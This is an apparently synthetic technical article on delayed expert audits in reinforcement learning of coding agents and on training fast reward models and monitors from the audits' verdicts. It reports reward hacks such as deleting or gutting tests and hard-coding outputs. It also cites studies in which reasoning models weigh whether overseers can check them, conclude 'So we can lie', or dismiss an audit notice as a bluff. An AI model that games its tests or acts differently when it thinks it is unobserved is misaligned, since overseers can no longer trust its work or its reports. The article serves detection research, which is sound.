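# Turning slow expert audits into fast monitors and reward models

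## Why a late expert verdict teaches a model little

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers train coding agents and chat models this way, and the results depend heavily on the scores. Experts can give very good scores. For example, an engineer who spends an afternoon on one piece of generated code may find that it passes its tests only because it detects them. But the engineer scores one attempt in that afternoon, and the algorithm may need hundreds of scores every 15 minutes.

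To deal with the delay, developers can train a fast model to predict the expert's verdict, correct the rewards of old attempts once the expert has finished, or return the model in training to an earlier state and retrain it. But the fast model only approximates the expert, so the model in training can learn to score well with it without producing better work.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as something that chooses actions or writes answers. One complete attempt at a task is an episode, or rollout. For language models the loop runs as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it: the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, a scorer rates them, and an optimiser takes gradient steps on the result. The slightly changed policy then generates the next batch. In the simplest family of algorithms, one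 step changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = η · mean over episodes y of [ A(y) · ∇ log π(y) ]

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy produces episode y, A(y) is how much that episode's reward exceeds the average, and η is the step size. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(y) makes y more probable. The update therefore makes episodes with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

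This rule doesn't depend on how an episode earned its reward. It reinforces a coding agent that deletes a failing test as strongly as one that fixes the bug, if both earn full marks. A way of earning reward without doing the task as intended is called an exploit, or reward hack.

When a program can't compute the reward, for instance by running tests, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives each episode a score for the policy to maximise. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives because a model fitted to human judgements replaces the reward that the environment provides in classical reinforcement learning. A monitor has a narrower job, flagging episodes likely to contain a particular kind of misbehaviour. Both are proxies, fast models that stand in for an expert.

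A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy's parameters at one point in training, from which developers can resume. A replay buffer stores past episodes and their rewards, which some algorithms reuse repeatedly. For example, the documentation of Ray, a software library for large-scale machine learning, describes an algorithm that re-samples old episodes for its updates and discards the oldest when the buffer is full.

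Algorithms that learn from stored episodes are off-policy, because an older version of the policy produced the data. On-policy algorithms learn only from fresh episodes, which they discard after use. According to OpenAI's tutorial on deep reinforcement learning, on-policy methods need more data but train more stably, because they optimise the policy's performance directly. This requires data from the current policy, since the average in the formula above is taken over that policy's behaviour.

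### Five hundred steps behind

Suppose a company trains a coding agent for 100 steps a day with 500 episodes per step, or 50,000 episodes a day. Its experts audit 200 of these, drawn at random. An audit is a slow, careful examination of one episode that ends in a verdict, which can be a score, a yes-or-no finding, a written critique, or all three. Each verdict comes back after five days.

Audits then cover 0.4% of episodes. By the time a verdict arrives, the policy has gone through 500 more steps and produced 250,000 more episodes. The version the expert examined still exists only if someone saved a checkpoint.

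The company could hold back every update until the verdicts are in. Training would then slow from 100 steps a day to one step every five days, so 500 steps would take 2,500 days, or almost seven years, instead of five days. It would actually take even longer, because experts who take in 200 episodes a day don't reach the end of a 500-episode batch until the third day, and the five-day wait for the last verdicts starts then. Hiring more experts would shorten the queue but not the five-day wait.

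So the agent trains on whatever fast reward is available, and the verdicts trail behind. How much do they lose by being late?

### Certainty, severity and celerity

Criminologists have long studied a version of this question. In *Deterrence*, Nagin describes theories of deterrence as resting on three properties of punishment. Certainty is the probability of a sanction once someone has committed an offence. Severity is how onerous the sanction is. Celerity, or immediacy, is how quickly the sanction follows the offence.

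The classic argument for speed comes from Beccaria's eighteenth-century *Of Crimes and Punishments*. He argued that prompt punishment is more just, because it spares the accused the torment of uncertainty, and also more useful. The sooner punishment follows a crime, the more firmly people connect the two, until they see the crime as the cause and the punishment as its necessary effect. If it comes late, they see only a terrible spectacle, separate from the crime. This argument is about how people associate ideas, so it would hold even for people who care about next year as much as tomorrow.

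Speed then dropped out of the theory for a long time. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave deterrence its standard economic form. Someone who stands to gain Y from an offence, and faces a punishment f with probability p, has the expected utility

p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

and commits the offence if this beats what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. The number of offences depends on p, on f and on a catch-all variable for everything else; delay has no term of its own. For offenders who are indifferent to risk, only the product p · f matters. Catching people costs money, so society would then do best to catch almost nobody and to punish those few enormously.

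The evidence on actual offenders weighs against that approach. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised trial he reviews, a near-certain threat of jail, even for a short time, got people to pay overdue fines. Lengthening sentences that are already long seems to deter little or not at all. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of an earlier essay by Nagin, even draconian punishment is ineffective when offenders see only a slim chance of being caught.

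The evidence for celerity is weaker, mostly because there is little data. A 2024 literature review by Tyler for the research firm NSI ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity, but its second place deserves less confidence than certainty's first. Nagin notes that researchers find immediacy hard to measure and that its effect is ambiguous even in theory. Anyone would rather pay a fine later, but a person facing some other punishment may rationally want to get it over with.

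Certainty is low in the invented case, where the chance of an audit is one in 250. Becker's logic would compensate with severity. Training by the formula above raises average reward, so it is risk-neutral in Becker's sense, and a penalty of 250 times the gain from an exploit would in theory cancel the incentive to exploit. That may not hold in practice. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected penalty. Those audits changed the reward immediately, however, so the result covers certainty and severity but not delay.

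### What happens during the delay

The usual reasons for punishing quickly do not carry over to training. A person may discount a distant penalty, but the update rule counts a one-point penalty the same whether the verdict took five minutes or five days. (Some algorithms discount rewards *within* an episode, but that discount does not depend on how long the verdict took.) Beccaria's worry does not apply either, because the company's records tie each verdict to the exact episode, down to the line of code the agent wrote, and that link is as strong on the fifth day as on the first.

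Nagin separates general deterrence, the effect of a threat of punishment, from specific deterrence, the effect of having been punished. The training rule has only specific deterrence, because parameters change in response to rewards that episodes have already received. A penalty that has not yet arrived has no effect. Meanwhile, the fast reward keeps reinforcing the exploit, making it more likely each time.

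Suppose the coding agent finds an exploit that at first occurs in one episode in 1,000, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.01. Over 500 steps, the odds grow by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145. The 1% growth per step is an assumption; a real exploit may spread faster, slower or in jumps.

| Day | Share of episodes with the exploit at day's end | Exploit episodes rewarded that day | Expected number among the 200 audits |
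|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 85 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 230 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2% | 620 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5% | 1,600 | 7 |
| 5 | 13% | 4,200 | 17 |
| 6 | 28% | 9,800 | 39 |
| 7 | 51% | 20,000 | 79 |

The first day's audits have less than a one-in-three chance of including the exploit. The first incriminating verdict will most likely come from the second day's sample, and it will arrive on day seven, when the exploit is spreading toward half of all episodes. If the company uses that verdict in training to penalize only the episode it concerns, the same day's training will also include about 20,000 episodes that reward the exploit. Rarity and delay compound each other, because early audits tend to miss a rare exploit, which then spreads while verdicts are pending.

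A developer who reads the verdict can repair the reward for all future episodes, and training will then start to make the exploit less common. But by then the policy has practiced the exploit for a week, and the company has paid for that week of training.

How fast does this happen outside a table of invented numbers? The run that Wang and colleagues describe most closely is near the example in scale, with 512 episodes a step for 600 steps. The policy was a small language model, and its reward came from a proxy reward model. Two stronger reward models, which the researchers call gold, defined true quality. Their capture index is

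1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

with both gains counted from the start of training. It is 0 when all of the proxy gain is real and 1 when none of it is. The index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. With the delay of the invented example, an expert's verdict on an episode from step 50 would have arrived at step 550, by which time a mild discrepancy had become a large one.

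That result comes from a single 600-step run in which two more models judged "true quality". The harm was also limited, since gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat instead of falling. The researchers credit this to a penalty on drifting too far from the starting policy. The averages don't show how odd the behaviour could become. With a different proxy, policies of the same kind learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it, which an expert would have noticed in the first few transcripts. These policies left 67% of plain factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% before reinforcement learning.

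Delay also makes the verdict itself somewhat less useful for training. The verdict describes an episode from an old policy, and the current policy may rarely produce such episodes, or may produce the same exploit in a form that looks different. *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024) studies a milder version of this problem, in which a model trains on samples from its own earlier iterations so that generation and learning can run at the same time. It reports that such samples give a worse training signal. Some algorithms tolerated them better than others, and larger policies tolerated them better than smaller ones, so a late verdict still has some value.

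### Models that reason about later review

The argument so far assumes that a penalty has no influence until it is applied. That may not always hold for a model that reasons in words before it acts. If its reasoning includes the possibility of a later check, that could change its behaviour before the check happens.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, traces such reasoning through part of the training of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. The post defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming increased during reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities, and newer models have shown the same trend. In one example, the instructions forbid using code for intermediate steps.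 The model reasons in writing about whether anyone could tell, concludes that an inspector would see the executed code, and decides to obey. In another, the task is impossible, and the model considers whether hidden tests might run after submission and expose a workaround.

The first of these looks like deterrence. But more thought about oversight did not bring better conduct overall, and in many of the test scenarios the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose during the same stretch of training. Reasoning about oversight can also favor misconduct. In one transcript, the model concludes "So we can lie" after inferring from the instructions that the overseers cannot check.

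A follow-up post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, comes closest to testing the threat of an audit directly. The prompt contains an instruction and a conflicting hint that the grader rewards an odd number. The researchers then added a notice that a given percentage of responses must be checked for compliance. The model responded somewhat to the stated percentage, but a late training checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when detection was almost certain. Telling the model that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation did not eliminate violations either. In some of those cases, the model had reasoned that the notice was a bluff and that the dataset was too big for anyone to review.

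A threat in a prompt is hard to interpret because the model may not believe it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing the model's beliefs through finetuning. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic articles and papers implying that graders reward honest admissions of failure, and another copy on ones implying that graders reward finishing the task at all costs. The difference in honesty between the copies was small for an early checkpoint of the o3 run and large for a late one.

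So an audit can shape a model's behaviour before the verdict arrives, provided the model believes the audit will happen. This partial exception is awkward to rely on. A model that behaves well because it expects to be checked may stop when it no longer expects that. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working where data retention is sensitive, which may conclude that nobody will log its actions for later review.

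### What a late verdict can still do

If the damage comes from the updates made before the verdict arrives, the company can intervene in three ways. One is to fit a proxy that predicts the verdict, so that every episode gets an estimate immediately. This requires past verdicts that include the kind of misconduct the company hopes to catch, and random audits supply those slowly while an exploit is rare. The company also has to keep refitting the proxy, because the newest verdicts always describe the policy from five days ago, and training constantly pushes the current policy toward whatever the proxy gets wrong.

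Relabelling means that when a verdict arrives, the company corrects the rewards of stored episodes and trains the policy on them again. This requires a replay buffer that goes back at least five days and an algorithm that can learn off-policy without becoming unstable. Since 249 episodes in 250 have no verdict of their own, a person or a program must also work out which of them share the fault.

Rollback discards the later training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. The checkpoint must come from before the exploit took hold, which requires an estimate of when that happened. The reward must also be repaired, because an agent retrained from that checkpoint on the same reward would probably find the same exploit again. In the invented case, rollback discards at least 500 steps, along with anything useful the agent learned in them.

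## Choosing which episodes experts audit and what they record

A proxy learns from experts' past verdicts. In the invented case, experts examine 200 of each day's 50,000 episodes, so the company has to decide which 200 they see, what they record, and what to assume about the other 49,800.

### Random audits

If every episode has the same chance of being audited, the share of bad episodes in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole day's training. The estimate may be off on a given day, but it won't be consistently too high or too low. Random audits also require no theory of what misconduct looks like, so they can find an exploit that nobody had thought of.

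They are poor at finding rare things, however. If a share p of episodes contains an exploit, n random audits find at least one case with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 200 audits, the chance that at least one audited episode contains the exploit is 87% if the exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, but only 18% if it occurs in 0.1%. Raising the second figure to 95% takes about 3,000 audits, or 15 days at 200 a day. If a day's 200 audits find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 750 bad episodes a day.

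A proxy needs many examples. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates how many random attempts it takes to collect failures from a robot that fails 0.036% of the time. On average, one failure takes about 2,800 attempts, and a hundred take 280,000. If the coding agent cheated at that rate, its experts would see one case every two weeks.

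### Targeted audits and their weights

The obvious remedy is to send experts the episodes that look suspicious. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, does this alongside random audits. Each year the agency draws about 15,000 tax returns at random within groups of similar taxpayers and examines them almost line by line to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. To collect unpaid tax, it separately audits returns that look suspicious to a risk model trained only on the random audits.

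Henderson and colleagues used data from the random audits to test whether one programme could both recover money and estimate average underpayment. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered money well, but it substantially biased the estimates, because they relied on the model's predictions for kinds of return that were never audited. Making even a small share of the audits random greatly reduced the bias, but was not guaranteed to remove it.

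To get a guarantee, the company can give every episode a known chance of an audit, higher for suspicious episodes but never zero, and then weight each verdict by the inverse of that chance. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated rate = (1/N) · sum over audited episodes i of v_i / π_i

N is the number of episodes, v_i is 1 if the verdict on episode i is bad and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the probability that the company would choose that episode for an audit. An audited episode that had a one-in-20 chance of being chosen counts as 20 episodes.

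Suppose the agent edited a test file in 2,000 of the day's episodes. The company uses half its audits on those episodes and half on the rest.

| Group | Episodes | Audits | Weight 1/π | Bad verdicts | Bad episodes they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edited a test file | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Agent left the tests alone | 48,000 | 100 | 480 | 1 | 480 |
| All | 50,000 | 200 | | 11 | 680 |

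The raw rate among audited episodes is 5.5%. The weighted estimate is 680 in 50,000, or 1.36%. At that rate, 200 purely random audits would have found about three bad episodes instead of eleven.

However, targeting does not improve the estimate of the rate, because a single bad verdict from the second group moves it by almost a full percentage point. If the true rates in the two groups are 10% and 1%, the standard error is 0.96 points, compared with 0.82 for a random sample of the same size. Targeting here yields four times as many examples to train on but a slightly less precise estimate. It would improve both if the filter caught nearly everything. With a true rate of 0.1% in the second group, the standard error would be 0.33 points, compared with 0.50 for a random sample.

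The large weights cause the trouble, and there are ways to soften them. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) uses the Hájek version of the estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights actually drawn instead of the known total, and accepts a little bias in exchange for lower variance. (With a fixed number of audits per group, as in the table, the weights always add up to N and the two versions agree.) *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a prediction for every episode and uses the audits to correct it:

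estimated rate = (1/N) · [ sum over all episodes of m_i + sum over audited episodes of (v_i − m_i) / π_i ]

Here m_i is a model's predicted probability that episode i is bad. When the model is accurate, the weights multiply only small errors. Inaccurate predictions make the final estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided that the company sets the audit probabilities beforehand and never uses an episode's verdict to train the model that predicts that verdict. When there is a budget for human labels, the paper recommends this kind of random auditing as the default, ahead of a panel of AI judges.

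A proxy needs the same weights in training, where 1/π multiplies each audited episode's contribution to the loss. Without them, the proxy learns from a sample in which half of all episodes edit the tests and one in 18 is bad, and its scores will reflect those rates. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It weights each exploit that an audit uncovers to estimate how a change in the policy's parameters would affect the exploit rate. For this to work, the verdicts must be correct, and every episode that earned the reward must have a positive chance of an audit, because no weight can compensate for a kind of episode that experts never see.

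All of this depends on the company having stored π for each audited episode when it chose that episode. Someone's reasons for choosing an episode usually can't be reconstructed later.

### What the expert writes down

A reward model has to predict a score, but a low score doesn't distinguish bad code from cheating. A monitor needs a yes-or-no answer to a specific question, such as whether the agent tampered with the tests. Recording the score and the answer takes little writing, and an expert who has just spent an afternoon on an episode knows much more than those two labels include.

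It is useful to record where an episode went wrong because a good result can hide the error. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), physicians audited a weighted sample of cases that clinical AI systems had handled. They judged the intermediate decisions as well as the final diagnosis, so the study could measure how often an acceptable diagnosis came after at least one unsafe decision. A coding agent could similarly disable a check halfway through and restore it before submitting. An expert who judges only the final files would pass that episode, and a proxy trained on the verdict would learn to pass it too.

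A written critique takes longest and is hardest to turn into a number. It is mainly useful for sorting failures by cause. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, and an AI grader checked each answer against a list of criteria. They collected 53,447 cases in which the grader newly credited a criterion that three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected. For each case, one of the three judges read both sides' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the grader had failed, and the researchers clustered these sentences. In 36% of cases, the grader had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35% it had read something into the answer that wasn't there, and in 29% it had accepted a loose match, for instance to the general topic. The proportions barely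 changed over training or between a weak grader and a strong one. Models wrote those explanations, but experts' critiques would allow the same sorting, and knowing that a grader accepts partly met criteria is more useful to a developer than having several thousand verdicts of "wrong".

### Attempts and successes

The yes-or-no question needs careful wording. For example, it should make clear whether deleting a failing test counts as an exploit when another test still fails and the episode earns no reward. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice affects a monitor trained on the resulting labels.

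Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, attempted programming problems over up to three turns, with feedback from visible tests after each. The model could edit the test file in one of two settings. Twelve hidden test cases per problem checked whether the code really worked. This produced 173,561 episodes with two labels each. The attempt label is positive if the final files show a shortcut, such as a weakened test or a hard-coded output. The success label also requires that the files passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged most episodes for shortcuts, and a rule labelled the rest.

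The researchers trained several kinds of monitor on each label, some reading the final files and others the model's internal activations. They measured the probability that a monitor scores a random bad episode above a random good one on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. With editable tests, monitors trained on successes ranked successes well, at 0.88 to 0.99, but reached only 0.13 to 0.65 on attempts. Most were below chance on attempts, so they tended to rate a failed attempt at cheating as less suspicious than honest work. Monitors trained on attempts reached 0.96 to 0.998 on attempts.

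The makeup of the training data could explain part of this result. Nearly all the successes came from the setting with read-only tests, so the success-trained monitors had seen little test tampering. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained both versions on editable-test episodes alone, with 294 positive examples each. A monitor that reads the model's activations then scored 0.94 with attempt labels and 0.44 with success labels. Another, which reads the activations after asking the model whether it had responded truthfully, scored 0.99 with attempt labels and 0.18 with success labels. Removing the failed attempts from the negative examples, so that they were no longer labeled as good, helped only partly.

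The gap was smaller with read-only tests, where some detectors did about equally well on either label. The study also used small models and a prompt telling them to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Removing that phrase did not reduce tampering when the tests were editable (the models took shortcuts in 19.5% of episodes without it and 16.3% with it). In the read-only setting, however, a neutral prompt cut the shortcut rate from 22% to 0.9%.

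The practical solution for the company is to have experts record the attempt and its success in separate fields. This also eases the problem of rarity. Of the editable-test episodes that Jiang and colleagues held out for testing, 2,478 contained an attempt and only 333 contained a success, so an expert looking for attempts has about seven times as many chances to notice that the agent has begun making them.

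### Episodes without a verdict

An episode isn't known to be good just because nobody has found it to be bad, and checking a small random sample of the episodes a filter discards can show what the filter misses. Jiang and colleagues at first sent the judge only episodes that contained a solution of some minimum length and either passed the visible tests or changed the test file. They labelled the rest honest. When they checked a random 1,000 of the skipped editable-test episodes, 104 contained shortcuts. In 99 of these, the model had emptied or gutted the test file without submitting a solution, so the length filter had excluded them. The researchers then had the judge examine all 4,292 episodes of that kind and found that 95.5% were shortcuts.

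Most of the coding agent's missing verdicts will never come because the experts didn't audit those episodes, and the audit probabilities account for these missing verdicts. Other verdicts are only late. If every audit takes exactly five days, the company can leave out the pending ones and accept that its results are five days old. But evidence of exploits and evidence of honesty may arrive at different speeds. The company might discover an exploit only when the code breaks in use weeks later, while nothing ever confirms that an honest episode was honest.

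Advertisers have the same difficulty, because someone who clicks on an advertisement may buy the product weeks later or never. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed fitting two models together, one for whether a purchase will ever happen and one for how long it takes. Applied to exploits, this gives

P(found bad by time t) = P(bad) · P(delay ≤ t, given that it is bad)

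If 1% of episodes are bad and 40% of the discoveries are in, the naive rate is 0.4%. Dividing by 0.4 recovers the true 1%. The model also shows what silence is worth for a single episode. Write p for the probability that the episode is bad before anyone has looked, and F for the share of discoveries that arrive by time t. If nobody has found anything by then, the probability falls to

p · (1 − F) / (1 − p · F)

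For a typical episode with p = 1% and F = 40%, this probability is 0.6%. If a proxy had put p at 50%, it would still be 37.5% with the same F, and counting the episode as good would give the next proxy a misleading training label. In this model, silence is weak evidence soon after an episode, but it eventually becomes almost as strong as a clean verdict.

Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential distribution, with discoveries most frequent at the start and then tapering off. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays are often periodic or otherwise irregular, so they estimate the shape from the data. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each silent case is to turn positive and refitting both models to those estimates. It predicted purchases better than the exponential version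 on real data. Expert verdicts probably need this flexibility, since they would tend to arrive in batches and on weekdays.

A lighter method, from *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020), keeps an ordinary classifier and reweights its training examples to make up for positives still labelled negative. Another treats silent cases as unlabelled and learns from them together with the positives. But most methods of this second kind assume that every positive is equally likely to be missing its label, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) notes. That assumption is false for delayed verdicts, because yesterday's bad episodes are much more likely to be missing theirs than last month's.

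*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from early, incomplete feedback with waiting for all of it, using data from the shopping platform Taobao. The task was to predict how much a buyer would spend in the week after a click. Only 40% of the final amount came from immediate purchases, and a little over 60% had arrived after a day. Even so, a model that learned from the partial amounts as they came in beat one that waited the full seven days for correct ones. Buying habits changed by the hour, so fresh data was more useful than complete data. A policy in training also changes quickly, so the company has reason to use early verdicts as long as it corrects for the ones still to come.

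The correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, which is doubtful where someone gains from going unnoticed. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one payment system, only 30% of defrauded cards were blocked within a day of the first fraud, and most within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that fraudsters adapt during this blind period while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate customers. Training may have a similar effect even without intent by the policy. If penalties remove the exploits that experts find quickly, the remaining ones take longer to find. A delay curve fitted to the old exploits then overstates the share of eventual discoveries already made, so the corrected rate is too low. The curve also omits exploits that nobody ever discovers.

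### When experts are wrong

Careful judges sometimes disagree about a verdict. Jiang and colleagues had one human annotator, with a language model's help in reading the code, label 305 episodes without seeing the existing labels. The annotator agreed with the existing labels on whether there was a shortcut in 97% of cases, but on its exact category in only 78.5%. Five of the nine disagreements about whether there was a shortcut concerned edits to the test file that the annotator did not regard as cheating, so they were more about the definition of cheating than about the facts.

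Agreement seems to be lower where quality is a matter of degree. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three AI judges matched human graders of medical and scientific answers with a macro-F1 of 79 to 81 out of 100. The researchers put this in the range of agreement between human raters on the HealthBench and PRBench benchmarks. Both studies mostly compare people with models, so they are only a rough guide to how often two engineers would disagree about the same episode.

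The company can measure how often experts are wrong by giving some episodes to two experts who work independently. If each is wrong with probability e and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement on 18% of episodes implies that each expert is wrong about 10% of the time. Twenty double audits a day would use a tenth of the budget and yield a hundred comparisons in five days.

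When exploits are rare, even small expert error rates can badly distort audit results. Suppose 1% of episodes are bad, and experts miss 10% of these and wrongly condemn 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 audits, they correctly condemn 90 episodes and wrongly condemn 198, so the apparent rate of bad episodes is 2.9% instead of 1%. A flawless monitor tested against these verdicts would seem to catch only 31% of bad episodes. Getting a second opinion only on condemned episodes, and counting an episode as bad only if both experts condemn it, removes most of the wrong condemnations. This leaves 81 correct condemnations and four mistaken ones, and adds about six audits a day in the invented case. However, it also raises the share of bad episodes missed from 10% to 19%.

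Errors of this kind limit what the company can measure more than what the proxy can learn. With the rates above, the chance that an episode receives a bad verdict is 0.02 + 0.88 times the chance that it is bad. Episodes that are more likely to be bad are therefore still more likely to receive a bad verdict, so a proxy with enough verdicts can learn to rank episodes correctly and may become more reliable than any single expert. The errors mean it needs many more verdicts to get there, which is a real drawback at 200 a day.

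Errors that experts share are worse. If a certain style of thorough-looking comment leads every engineer to mistake a hard-coded answer for a real algorithm, they will consistently approve it, and a proxy trained on their verdicts will learn to approve it too. More audits reinforce the error. Double audits don't reveal it, because both experts make the same mistake, and inverse-probability weights scale it up to the whole population. The company can mix episodes with known exploits into the 200 and count how many the experts miss, but this gives an error rate only for tricks the company already knows about.

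## Training the fast proxy and refitting it on new verdicts

A proxy for the coding agent has to score 500 episodes about every 14 minutes, but it has only 200 verdicts a day to learn from. Developers usually build one from an existing language model that can already read code, so it only has to learn what the experts look for.

### Scores and comparisons

The standard reward model is a language model with one small layer added on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the finished episode into a single number r(y). If the experts gave each episode y a score s, the company can fit r by regression, adjusting the parameters to make the squared error (r(y) − s)² small. One eccentric score can dominate a batch under squared error. The Huber loss limits this by growing more slowly once the error d = r(y) − s passes a chosen cut-off δ:

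L = ½ d² if |d| ≤ δ, and δ · (|d| − ½ δ) otherwise

Experts may find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to put a number on either. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the usual loss for such comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers episode a to episode b as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

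The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.05 when the model scores the chosen episode three points above the rejected one and 3.05 when the chosen episode is three points below, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A Bradley–Terry model can therefore rank attempts at the same task, but its scores have no natural zero to separate acceptable from unacceptable work.

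Comparisons also require two audited attempts at the same task. If the agent makes eight attempts at each task, 200 random audits contain about three such pairs, so the company would have to deliberately audit several attempts at the same task. An expert who ranks eight attempts produces 28 comparisons, though they are far from independent. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, it found that a reward model overfits if such comparisons are shuffled through the training data. As Lambert describes, OpenAI put all the comparisons from one prompt into a single averaged update.

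This kind of model is fast because it scores an episode by reading the transcript once, without generating any text. It also learns nothing from the experts' critiques.

### Classifiers and probes

For the yes-or-no part of a verdict, the company can train a classifier that outputs the probability p that an episode is bad. With v = 1 for a bad verdict and 0 for a good one, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

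L = −[ v · log p + (1 − v) · log(1 − p) ]

multiplied by the episode's audit weight if the company targeted its audits.

The classifier can be a full language model or a probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the policy's activations. Activations are the numbers the policy already computes internally, so running a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) applies a linear probe to all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. The model itself needs about 140,000 times as many, roughly two for each of its 27 billion parameters.

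A cheap proxy can still be accurate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that outperformed prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Error fell further when the system used the probe's extreme scores directly and sent the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model, although the error bars on that result are wide. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9 on detecting harmful requests, against 88.2 for a probe with 1.4 million.

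A probe can learn a simple concept from very little data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) fitted its probes on 80 labelled sentences, for distinctions such as positive versus negative sentiment. Detecting cheating in a long coding session is much harder, and if 1% of episodes were bad, 80 random audits would contain about one. Most of the expense is in the labels because, as *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, developers can fit a probe on stored activations without running the large model again.

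With a five-day delay, the company has to store those activations when the episode runs, or keep the checkpoint and run the transcript through it later. Either way, the activations come from an old policy, whose internal representations may differ from the current one's. The company can instead run the audited transcripts through the current policy and refit the probe on the new activations, which takes one pass per audited episode.

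### Graders that write before they score

A language model can also grade episodes from a prompt that describes the task and the criteria. This needs no training, and a developer can write the criteria after reading a few expert critiques. Grading this way takes more compute because the model writes out its reasoning before each score, and developers often average several gradings to reduce noise. At six gradings per episode, the company would need 300,000 gradings a day.

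A general model may also be inaccurate. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, transcript and official outcome of a few dozen agent runs and asked which ones contained reward hacking. It missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The sample is small, but the paper plausibly attributes the errors to missing evidence. The transcript shows what the agent tried, but the evidence that an exploit affected the reward is elsewhere, for instance in the grading program's source code. An expert would look at that evidence, but a proxy without access to it has to guess at part of the verdict.

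To teach a grader the experts' own way of judging, the company can fine-tune a language model to reproduce the critique and then the score. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting text,

L = −sum over tokens t of log p(c_t | episode, c_1 … c_(t−1))

where c_1, c_2 and so on are the successive tokens, or word fragments, of the expert's critique and score. One verdict then supplies several hundred training targets instead of one.

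However, training a model to imitate critiques does not reliably make it a better judge. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight models to predict which of two answers people preferred. Fine-tuning on 12,000 human critiques lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 61.4%, but raised the 12-billion-parameter model's from 63.1% to 65.2%. Reinforcement learning on 60,000 preference labels, which rewarded the models for picking the preferred answer, produced higher accuracy for both, at 65.9% and 67.4%.

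But a judge with two options is right half the time by chance, so that reward often reinforces a bad critique that happened to end in the right choice. Li and colleagues therefore used the human critiques to train a second model, which lists the points that a sound critique of a given pair should cover. For correct choices, the judge earned a bonus proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points its critique got right, u the number it left out and e the number it got wrong. Accuracy rose to 69.2% and 70.3%. For the larger model, the share of correct choices that rested on an unreliable critique was 17%, compared with 26% when the researchers removed the bonus. Gains appeared with 3,000 human critiques and grew with 12,000. At 200 audits a day, the experts would need 15 days to write the first number and 60 to write the second.

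### Two experiments with a simulated expert

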